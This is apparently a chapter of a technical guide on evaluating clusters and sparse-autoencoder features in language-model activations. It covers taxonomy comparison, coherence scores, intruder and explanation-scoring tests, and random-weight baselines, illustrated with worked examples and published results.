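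Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) studied parent and child concepts in Pythia in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, using single neurons instead of clusters. They collected the neurons that distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences. In Pythia-12B, a larger model, 42 per cent of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" also responded to "animal", against 0.6 and 8.3 per cent in two baselines. Across ten categories, the share ranged from 32 to 76 per cent. Some of the overlap may come from shared vocabulary, because sentences about dogs and cats often mention animals.

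In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map from each child's inner-layer activation to its parent's, using models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the map on branches left out of training, such as places in Asia and Africa after training on the other continents. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map's parent vectors picked the right parent for 68 per cent of places and 93 per cent of organisations, compared with 41 and 35 per cent for centroids, which average the children's activations. A centroid may therefore be a poor stand-in for the parent category even if the model represents the hierarchy well. These percentages cover only relations that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

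Some of the errors broke inheritance. The method placed the city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia, and it classed the dolphin as both a cetacean and a fish. Measuring accuracy separately at each level would hide such contradictions, so it helps to count how often the whole chain is consistent.

### Testing a proposed tree

A cluster tree can be tested by comparing it with an outside taxonomy. WordNet is the usual choice, but it has odd intermediate categories, such as "chordate" below "animal". Fedzechkina and colleagues found its hierarchy unintuitive and wrote their own lists. A word can also have several senses, and a category can have several parents. Nava and Wyart kept only words with one sense among their candidates, and chose the parent that gave the longest path to the root. One should make these choices and finalize the cluster tree before comparing it with the taxonomy.

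We can compare a cluster tree with a taxonomy by correlating two measures for each pair of words, the height at which they first join in the tree and the number of steps between them in the taxonomy. For example, a taxonomy might separate the animals "dog" and "cat" from the plants "oak" and "rose". If the tree pairs "dog" with "cat" and "oak" with "rose", both at the same height, the correlation is 1. If it instead pairs "dog" with "oak" and "cat" with "rose", the correlation is −0.5. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) used a correlation of this kind to compare an image classifier with WordNet. The correlation reached 0.6 halfway through training and then declined.

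Shuffling the labels shows how large a correlation chance can produce. The test keeps the tree, reassigns the words to its leaves at random and recomputes the correlation, perhaps 1,000 times. In a balanced tree with four words, a third of all arrangements match perfectly, so even a correlation of 1 is weak evidence. With eight words, only one in 315 does. Methods that train a classifier or a map need a stricter control, because the classifier or map could memorise a label for each word. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, gave every word a random label, trained a second classifier on those labels and subtracted its score. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) used randomly generated trees for the same purpose.

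Held-out words are a better test than held-out links. If the training data include the links from dog to canine and from canine to mammal, the link from dog to mammal follows without any model. In *Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2026), a baseline that only combined known WordNet links recovered about 80 per cent of the held-out ones. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (2021) avoided this problem by using entirely different concepts for training and testing. For a cluster tree, one can leave all occurrences of some words out of the clustering, then assign their activations to the finished tree and check whether they fall in the right branch at every level. Leaving out a whole branch, as Sakata and colleagues did, is an even harder test.

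A tree that passes may still lack distinct categories, because distances can follow a taxonomy even when its categories overlap. In *CALE* (2025), the embedding models' similarities had a correlation above 0.5 with WordNet's. But their silhouette scores, with WordNet's synonym sets as the clusters, stayed below 0.1, which means that the sets overlapped heavily. The claim that siblings exclude each other therefore needs its own test. One option is to train separate classifiers for "bird" and "mammal", which can both accept the same activation, and check how often they do.

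## Scoring coherence

A cluster is coherent if its members belong together. Researchers judge this by measuring the distances between activations, comparing clusters with existing categories, or having a person or a language model read examples. The same clusters can do well by one measure and badly by another, so a coherence score means little unless we know which measure was used.

### Distances and directions

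The silhouette score of a single point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster. A score of 0 means it is equally close to both, and a negative score suggests that it belongs in the other one.

Suppose the points A(0,0), B(0,1) and C(1,0) form one cluster, and D(4,4), E(4,5) and F(5,4) form another. A is 1 away from both B and C, so its mean distance to the rest of its own cluster is a = 1. It is 5.66 from D and 6.40 from each of E and F, so its mean distance to the other cluster is b = 6.15. Its score is therefore 5.15/6.15, or 0.84. The average over all six points is 0.80. Moving F into a third cluster of its own lowers the average to 0.45, because D is then as close to F as to E and scores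 0.

The silhouette score is harder to interpret in hundreds of dimensions. Suppose two clusters in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 10 apart. They hardly overlap, since the midpoint between them is five standard deviations from each centre. But small differences add up over 768 coordinates, so two members of the same cluster are typically √(2 × 768) = 39.2 apart. Members of different clusters are typically √(2 × 768 + 10²) = 40.4 apart, so the silhouette is only 0.03. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The silhouettes below 0.1 that *CALE* reported for WordNet's synonym sets may therefore reflect the number of dimensions as well as overlap between the sets.

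Rumbelow uses a simpler measure for exemplar partitioning, called member coherence. After centring each member and scaling it to length 1, one averages the vectors and takes the length of the average:

c = ‖x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ‖ / n

If all members point the same way, c is 1. Two members at right angles give 0.71, and two opposite ones give 0. The measure depends on cluster size, because

c² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) r

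where r is the average cosine similarity between different members. If the members are unrelated and r is 0, a cluster of four still has a coherence of 0.5, while a cluster of 400 has 0.05. It is therefore safer to compare clusters of similar size, or to report r instead. In Gemma-2-2B, coherence alone only weakly predicted which regions would reappear when the activations arrived in a different order, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.43.

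Neither measure can show that there is a gap between clusters. When k-means cuts an evenly filled circle into seven arcs, each arc has a member coherence of 0.97 and the average silhouette is about 0.5, even though there are no gaps between the arcs. The average obscures this because it combines points in the middle of an arc, where the silhouette is 0.74, with points on a border, where it is 0. Looking at the scores of the points nearest the borders helps.

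### Matching existing categories

If each activation has a label, such as a part of speech, one can check whether the clusters match the labels. Purity is the share of activations that have the most common label in their cluster. It is always 1 when every activation has its own cluster, so splitting the data too finely can inflate the score.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) counters this by taking the number and sizes of the clusters into account:

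NMI = 2 I(C, L) / (H(C) + H(L))

H(C) is the entropy of the clusters, meaning how uncertain we are about which cluster a random activation belongs to, and H(L) is the entropy of the labels. I(C, L) is how much knowing the cluster reduces our uncertainty about the label. The table shows both scores for ten nouns and ten verbs.

| Clusters | Purity | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster with all 20 words | 0.50 | 0 |
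| Two clusters, with nine nouns and a verb in one and nine verbs and a noun in the other | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Twenty clusters of one word | 1.00 | 0.38 |

NMI is higher for the two large clusters, which a person would also prefer. But it is still 0.38 when each of the twenty words is its own cluster, a grouping that takes no knowledge of grammar. Other measures, such as the adjusted Rand index, correct for chance agreement.

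Purity and NMI describe a whole clustering. To find which individual clusters match a category, one can set a minimum share of a cluster's words that must belong to it. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) set this minimum at 90 per cent for BERT and six other models, using Ward's method to make 1,000 clusters per layer. The categories included letter sequences, suffixes, parts of speech and WordNet classes. Depending on the model, between 43.6 and 72.4 per cent of the clusters matched at least one category.

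The printed formula for this score divides the number of shared words by the size of the human category, but the examples divide it by the size of the cluster. A reimplementation that followed the printed formula could never match a cluster of 20 nouns to "noun", because that category contains thousands of words.

The percentage also depends on the list of categories. When Sajjad and colleagues merged detailed parts of speech into broader ones, for instance by treating all verb forms as verbs, the share of BERT's clusters that matched a part of speech rose from 13 to 42 per cent, although the clusters had not changed. In one model, as many as 48 per cent of the clusters matched a letter sequence, so a high total can come largely from spelling.

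A cluster can be coherent without matching a category on the list. One unaligned cluster combined country names with their related adjectives, and another held several forms of verbs with similar meanings. A person would see at once what the words in each cluster had in common, but the list had no single category for either.

Labels can also come from the whole text instead of the word. Garg and colleagues used the positive and negative labels of film reviews to calculate the purity of CLVQ-VAE's clusters in RoBERTa. The average was 0.69, against 0.50 for random assignment. In a negative review, the word "entertainment" went to a cluster that was 91 per cent negative, and in a positive review it went to one that was 97 per cent positive, so the clusters reflected more than the word. However, the researchers had first fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify these reviews, and that training strongly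 favours separating positive from negative. The baseline of 0.50 is also too low for small clusters. If ten tokens are labelled positive or negative by coin toss, the more common label covers 62 per cent of them on average. Shuffling the labels and recalculating purity gives a baseline that accounts for cluster size.

### Detecting named concepts

Another approach starts with a concept and looks for a cluster that can detect it. *AxBench* (2025) provides 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", along with texts written by a language model that do or don't express each one.

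Rumbelow tested exemplar partitioning on Gemma-2-2B-it with 144 training texts and 72 test texts per concept, half of them containing the concept. A region's score for a text was the highest cosine similarity between the region's mean and any of the text's activations. For each concept, Rumbelow chose the region that best separated the training texts and then evaluated it on the test texts. The results are AUROC values, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

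| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained on labelled activations | 0.946 |
| Best of 5,796 regions, using region means | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | 0.931 |
| Prompted detector given the concept's description | 0.921 |
| Best of 16,384 SAE features | 0.911 |
| Best of 5,796 regions, using exemplars | 0.832 |
| SAE feature originally paired with the concept | 0.755 |

The regions scored higher than the best SAE features, although building them took far less data. But the bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and not the model's activations, came within 0.006 of their score. This is probably because of how the texts were made. A language model that writes about debugging will use words like "error" and "breakpoint", so a detector for those words will also detect the concept. The regions may still capture more than vocabulary, because two detectors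 can reach similar scores in different ways. Testing this would require texts that express a concept without its usual words, or that use those words in another sense.

The benchmark's final score also includes only the winning regions. With 500 concepts, at most 500 of the 5,796 regions can win, so more than nine-tenths are left out. A high average is good evidence that the partition contains useful detectors, but weak evidence that a typical region is coherent.

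The bottom row gives a reason to be cautious about written descriptions. Each concept in *AxBench* comes from an automatic description of an SAE feature, yet that feature detected the concept much worse than the best feature in the dictionary did. In many cases, then, the description must have fitted another feature better.

### Finding the intruder

In 2009, Chang and others introduced word intrusion to evaluate topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents. A participant sees several words from one topic plus one word from elsewhere and tries to pick the odd one out. Most people would pick "butter" from "goal, striker, referee, butter, offside". If the topic words have nothing in common, people can only guess. Participants don't have to name the topic, which helps when a group is easy to recognise but hard to describe.

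Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAE features from SmolLM2-135M, a small GPT-style model. Their SAEs used MLP outputs rather than the residual stream. For each question they took four short texts in which a feature was active and one intruder in which it wasn't. The four came from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so strong and weak examples did not appear together. They highlighted the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting did not reveal which text was the intruder.

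Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features and found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by guessing. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, though the human scores were mostly higher. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27 per cent, so a weak judge can make coherent groups look incoherent.

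The same test works for clusters if distance from the centroid replaces feature strength. Intruders from the nearest cluster make the test harder than random ones do, because a weekday is harder to tell from a month than from a punctuation mark.

### Scoring written explanations

Automated explanation scoring uses two language models. The first reads examples from a feature or cluster and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. The second uses the explanation to make predictions about new examples. A post by EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo and Belrose belong, describes several versions of this for GPT-2's SAE features:

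- In simulation, the second model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths.
- In detection, it decides which texts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlights are in the right places.
- In generation, it writes new texts from the explanation, and the score is how many of them activate the feature.

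Suppose a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow. Simulation favours the broad explanation, because the predicted strengths can correlate well with the real ones even if the second model marks every "stop". The narrow one can score well on generation, because every text with "don't stop" will activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that explanations which identify the right tokens but ignore the context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Using both tests therefore helps to show what an explanation has missed.

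All these versions rely on the text in which a feature is active, but some features are easier to understand from their effect on the output. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia that was active on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but it raised the output scores of "her", "she" and "herself". Any test based on examples would score this feature as incoherent. A cluster could have the same problem if its members lead to similar next-word predictions but come from unrelated contexts.

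The scores also depend heavily on the details of the procedure. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 SAE features of Pythia-160M several times, changing one thing at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If each feature gets the same score every time, the ICC is 1. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

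| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The second row is the most worrying because drawing new examples from the same corpus changed which features scored well. For simulation and detection, the top ten features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as expected by chance. Some of the disagreement between corpora may be real, since a feature for program code will do badly on Wikipedia, but that explanation doesn't apply to two random draws from the same corpus.

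Averages were much steadier, with the mean detection score ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora. So an average over hundreds of features may be usable even though a list of the ten best isn't. Small differences between averages are still hard to interpret, because the type of SAE explained less than 7 per cent of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, compared with 59 per cent for the random draw. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with clusters, but scoring them involves the same random steps, so a sensible precaution is to score each cluster on several independent draws and report the spread.

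### Decoys and the best examples

In the 2026 study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could tell real clusters from mixed ones about 97 per cent of the time. Each of the 500 trials paired 20 short texts from one cluster with a decoy set of one text from each of 20 other clusters, and every text had one token highlighted. Guessing would have been right half the time. In the same test on an SAE with 65,536 features, the judge picked the real set about 79 per cent of the time.

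With 500 trials, a difference of 18 points is too large to be luck, but the test was easier for clusters than for SAE features. The 20 texts were always the best available examples, either those nearest the cluster's centroid or those with the highest feature strength. At the level of 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so the top 20 were the best 0.01 per cent. Each SAE feature had only about 39 candidates, so its top 20 were about half of them and included many weak examples. The researcher recognised this as a possible explanation for the difference. It still applies at the finest level of the tree, where 2,048 clusters had about 5,000 candidates each and the top 20 were the best 0.4 per cent.

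A fairer comparison would use random members of each group, or the same fraction of the candidates. The published figures can't show whether it would still favour the clusters. A cluster can also easily pass the decoy test for shallow reasons. If the highlighted token in all 20 texts is the word "in", the judge will see the pattern immediately, and an untrained model might well produce such a cluster.

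Judging a cluster only by the members nearest its centroid overstates its coherence, because those members are usually more alike than the rest. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 members, of which the 500 nearest the centroid are weekday names and the others are assorted nouns. A judge shown the 20 nearest the centroid will see only weekdays, call the cluster perfectly coherent and label it "weekdays", although the label is wrong for 95 per cent of its members.

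This happens with SAE features too. Paulo and Belrose found the intruder 78 per cent of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations, against 65 per cent overall. They also had Llama 3.1 70B look for intruders that activated the same feature at a different strength. It found them 51 per cent of the time when the other four examples came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, so strong and weak examples of one feature can be visibly different. In EleutherAI's work on GPT-2, explanations based only on the top examples were too narrow and scored worse than those based on the whole range.

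One can sort a cluster's members by distance from the centroid, divide them into ten equal groups, and test the same number from each. Accuracy that stays high through the last group is much better evidence than 97 per cent accuracy on the top 20 members. If accuracy falls sharply after the second group, the label should cover only the centre of the cluster.

### When the scores disagree

Different measures can lead to opposite choices about the number of clusters for the same data. When Sajjad and colleagues varied this number, the silhouette score was highest at 10 clusters, which lumped most of the vocabulary into a few huge groups. Alignment with human categories rose as the clusters got smaller, because even a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective". The overall trends were similar with 600 and 1,000 clusters.

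Human annotators often judge more clusters coherent than matching against a list of categories does. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators found a shared property in 87 per cent of the clusters they examined from BERT's final layer, while only 47 per cent of BERT's clusters, averaged over all layers, matched one of Sajjad and colleagues' categories. The choice of layers may explain some of the gap. But annotators can also make up a description after seeing the words, and with enough effort they can find something in common among almost any ten.

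Agreement among judges doesn't settle the question either. Garg and colleagues showed 14 people word clouds made from clusters and asked them to guess, without seeing the film review, whether the model had classified it as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 78 per cent of the time with clusters from CLVQ-VAE and 54 per cent of the time with clusters from Ward clustering. Random guesses would match about 50 per cent of the time.

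This is encouraging for CLVQ-VAE, but the study used only 19 sentences, so the difference is about five sentences. It also measured how well a cluster conveys sentiment, which is narrower than coherence. A cluster of directors' surnames would be coherent but wouldn't help participants guess the model's prediction. For Ward clustering, the participants agreed with each other moderately well (0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), even though they were right barely more than half the time. They often saw the same sentiment in a word cloud, but it often differed from the model's prediction.

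Judges may also prefer clusters that have little effect on the model's predictions. When Yu and colleagues compared clusters from Llama-2-7B on news articles, the language models acting as judges gave k-means the best average rank, 1.19 out of 3. But removing a k-means cluster's direction changed the model's confidence by only 0.010, compared with 0.026 for Ward clustering and 0.028 for VQLC.

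## Testing against chance and surface form

A cluster can score well on coherence even if the model has learned nothing, because the text itself is structured. Words recur, some words usually appear together, and most documents stay on one topic. An untrained network preserves much of this structure in its activations. Every occurrence of "Monday" starts from the same token embedding, so the vectors for those occurrences can stay close together through every layer. A clustering algorithm will group them, and a judge will easily see what they share.

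Random weights can preserve more than word identity. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few properties and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of the same few properties with the same strengths, but in new directions. Activations also carry information about the surrounding words. In a freshly initialised model attention is nearly even, so each position receives roughly an average of the earlier words, and activations from a football report may cluster together for that reason alone.

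### Five baselines

A baseline repeats the analysis with one possible cause of the result taken away. This table runs from the most lenient to the strictest.

| Baseline | How to make it | What a clearly better score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Keep the clusters and reassign the labels at random | The clusters are related to the labels |
| Random groups | Fill groups of the same sizes with random activations | The members share more than any batch of text from that corpus |
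| Embedding clusters | Cluster the embedding table and put each occurrence in its token's cluster | The layers have added something to the embeddings |
| Token and position | Replace each activation with an average for its token and position, then cluster | The context matters |
| Random weights | Run the same text through an untrained copy of the model and repeat every step | Training produced the difference |

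Shuffled labels are a weak baseline, since even clustering by spelling would match parts of speech better than chance. Random groups mainly test whether the judge can recognise an incoherent group. A harder comparison uses a random activation and its nearest neighbours, because a real cluster should be more coherent than an arbitrary neighbourhood.

The embedding baseline matters for any cluster of related words. Features for compass directions already form a group in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, so a compass cluster in layer 8 may come straight from the embedding table. Training also shapes that table, so such a cluster may still reflect something learned, but in the embeddings rather than in the layers.

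For the token-and-position baseline, one replaces each activation with

x̂ = μ + tok + pos

where μ and pos are the layer's mean and the position part, as before, and tok is the average departure from μ for that token. Every "bank" at position 20 then has the same vector, whatever the sentence is about. A weekday cluster might do just as well on these averages as on the real activations. That wouldn't disqualify it as a concept, because weekday names are more or less a fixed list of words, but it would mean that the cluster is not evidence about context.

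The random-weights baseline also includes context mixed in by attention. Pythia's step-0 checkpoints are ready-made untrained models for this test. The untrained model needs its own means, scaling and clusters, computed with the same settings as for the trained model.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 suggested that SAE reconstruction errors disturb the model's predictions far more than random changes do. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* chose the random changes in a better way, and the errors no longer looked abnormal.

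### One direction, several meanings

A judge can also find meaning in random directions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through BERT and recorded one final-layer vector per sentence. They looked at the sentences with the highest values on individual coordinates of these vectors, which they called neurons.

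For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Anyone who used only one of these corpora would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

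To see how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the ones that most activated a neuron, the ones that scored highest along a random direction or ones chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
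| 29 random draws | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The last row also shows the risk of relying on one reader, who would on average have seen a pattern in about a third of the random draws. Across the four corpora, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the annotators, some of whom found patterns far more readily than others, and partly to geometry. Sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar content, so the extreme sentences along almost any direction may come from one neighbourhood and have something in common. But each corpus occupies its own region of the space, so the extreme sentences in another corpus come from a different neighbourhood.

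Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs in any one corpus and for 1.9 per cent in all four. The second figure is far above chance, so some directions do have a general meaning, but most of the patterns found in a single corpus did not hold in all four.

They recommend testing every interpretation on several corpora. This takes little work for clusters. One keeps the centroids, assigns activations from a second corpus to them, and asks a judge who hasn't seen the original label to describe the new members.

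### Trained and untrained Pythia models

The most thorough use of random weights as a baseline comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model;
- the step-0 checkpoint;
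- a model with all weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and output tables left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for a token each time the token occurred.

The control removes word identity, because two occurrences of "Monday" have nothing in common when they enter the model. All three random models preserve word identity.

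Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature and then did the fuzzing test, which involves judging whether the right tokens are highlighted. On Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores didn't distinguish trained from random models at 410M either. Random models scored relatively badly at the smallest sizes, such as Pythia-70M, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. The test may therefore have some value for the very smallest models, but we can't assume that it does.

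Training the SAEs on more data did not change the result. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with a tiny dictionary and only four active features per token reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its explanation scores hardly changed.

Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. They measured this spread using entropy, which is zero if only one token ever activates the feature. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

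In their printed examples, a layer-12 feature from the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, training simulators or sports shoes. Another feature, from a model with redrawn weights, had an explanation that began "Adjectives describing size", but its top examples all had the word "small". Such an explanation can do well at fuzzing, because "small" does describe size, even though the feature doesn't cover the category that the explanation suggests. By contrast, a layer-8 feature from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development. Only the trained model had features that were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain.

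Heap and colleagues conclude that explanation scores are useful but insufficient. They advise routinely running a randomised model and adding measures of how abstract a feature is. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in an appendix to *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once for the finished model and once for step 0, when its weights were still random. Classifiers trained directly on the activations, without an SAE, identified properties such as the language of a text or a person's profession with 94 per cent accuracy in the trained model and 84 per cent in the random one. If the random model's activations preserve which words a text contains, that would explain its high accuracy, since those words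 often reveal the text's language and topic. Only the remaining ten percentage points need to come from training.

The SAE results were mixed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting a property from a few features (sparse probing) | Trained model clearly ahead |
| Removing a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Trained model clearly ahead |
| Automated explanations | Trained model slightly ahead |
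| Disabling one category's classifier without harming the others | Random model ahead |

Karvonen and colleagues caution against treating the last result as evidence that the random model is better, because the test measures changes in accuracy and the random model's classifiers start from a lower accuracy. In a later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concluded that nobody should use the second and fourth tests in the table to evaluate SAEs, and found problems with noise in the others. Sparse probing is therefore the best evidence in this table that training affected the SAE's features.

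Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that their explanation scores may differ from those of Heap and colleagues because their own study used detection, which tests whole texts, instead of fuzzing. This can't fully account for the difference, since Heap and colleagues also ran detection and again got similar curves for trained and random models.

A comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and others on Twitter. According to the comment, they accepted the results as valid but thought the explanation procedure was partly responsible for them. The commenter added that SAEs could be expected to learn features of the data rather than of the model. If that's right, SAEs can still be used to describe text, but there is less reason to think their features reveal how the model works.

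### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and left parts of the SAE random instead. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, both larger than the small models, and three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and training adjusts the encoder.
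- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the random weights that largely determine which tokens activate a feature stay fixed, while training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs. Probing uses the single best feature to predict a property of a text. Causal editing swaps feature values, for instance so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

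| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, and neither does as well on the other test. The interpretability score is GPT-4o mini's accuracy in a detection test. The soft-frozen decoder also came close to the trained SAEs on this test, at 0.88, but only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

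Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAE also slightly overstates their performance. Across two SAE types and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the differences are often small, and a user who saw only a baseline's probing score of 0.69 would have no reason to suspect that its directions were random.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction d can satisfy the limit by being

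d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where r is its random start and v is any direction at right angles to r. Training is free to choose v, so the feature can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that matters to the model, far more than the 0.02 or so that is typical of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has almost no chance of getting within 0.8 of a given true direction, which is correct, but 0.6 may be enough for editing. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for v. Causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the objection explains some of the result at most.

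A second experiment avoided this problem because the true directions were known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active often but most rarely. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, while the other three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions that make up the data, especially the rare ones.

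SAE researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They advise training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the comparison with several seeds and interpreting each measure separately.

These baselines keep a trained language model, so they test what the SAE's training adds, not what the model learned. The frozen decoder is especially useful for anyone who clusters decoder directions, because its directions are random. If HDBSCAN finds as many clusters among them as among trained directions, the number of clusters is not evidence of structure.

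### A test of word against sense

Suppose k-means on layer 6 of Pythia-160M gives a cluster of 400 activations, and a judge labels it "finance". These figures are invented, but the test needs only the model, its step-0 checkpoint and a few hundred sentences.

The first step is to count the distinct words, after merging variants such as "bank" and "Bank", which are separate tokens. The cluster contains "bank" 370 times and "loan", "lender" and "deposit" 10 times each. Four words sounds like a category, but the entropy is

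H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 0.50 bits

where pᵢ is the share of word i. That is the entropy of 2^0.50, or about 1.4, equally common words. If each word had occurred 100 times, the figure would be 4. This cluster is close to the one-word groups that random models produce.

The next test keeps the word fixed and varies its sense. In a GPT-style model, later words can't affect the activations at "bank", so the clue to its sense has to come first, as in "The accountant walked to the bank" and "The fisherman walked to the bank". The two sentences differ in one word and have "bank" in the same position. The researcher writes 200 such pairs, prepares the activations as before and assigns each to its nearest centroid. Two further sets of sentences keep "accountant" but replace "bank", one with "lender" and the other with "bus".

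The researcher then clusters the step-0 activations with the same settings, picks the cluster with the most occurrences of "bank" and runs the same sentences. The table shows how many test activations fall in the chosen cluster.

| Test word and clue | Trained model | Step-0 model |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" after a money clue | 82% | 96% |
| "bank" after a river clue | 11% | 93% |
| "lender" after a money clue | 64% | 1% |
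| "bus" after a money clue | 3% | 0% |

In the trained model, changing the sense moves "bank" out of the cluster in most pairs, giving a gap of 71 points. To estimate the gap expected by chance, one can randomly swap the two sense labels within each pair and recompute the gap, perhaps 1,000 times. With 200 pairs, the result would rarely exceed about 15 points. At step 0, before training, the gap is 3 points, so the clue word hardly affects the result. The token-and-position baseline would give a gap of zero because it assigns the same vector to both uses.

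The other rows help in choosing the cluster's label. "Lender" mostly falls in the cluster, so the cluster covers more than one sense of one word, even though "bank" dominated the original sample. "Bus" falls outside it, so the cluster doesn't simply contain whatever follows "accountant". The accurate label would have been "the word *bank*" if "bank" had fallen in the cluster in both senses, or "*bank* in the sense of a financial institution" if "lender" had fallen outside it.

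Even categories with few ambiguous words usually have one or two. "May" can be a month or a surname, and "Friday" is also a character in *Robinson Crusoe*.

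## Testing whether the clusters return

A cluster can pass every test against chance in one run and be missing from the next. K-means starts from random centroids, every corpus is a sample of text, and SAEs and language models start training from random weights. A researcher can repeat a study with any one of these changed, and each change tests a different claim.

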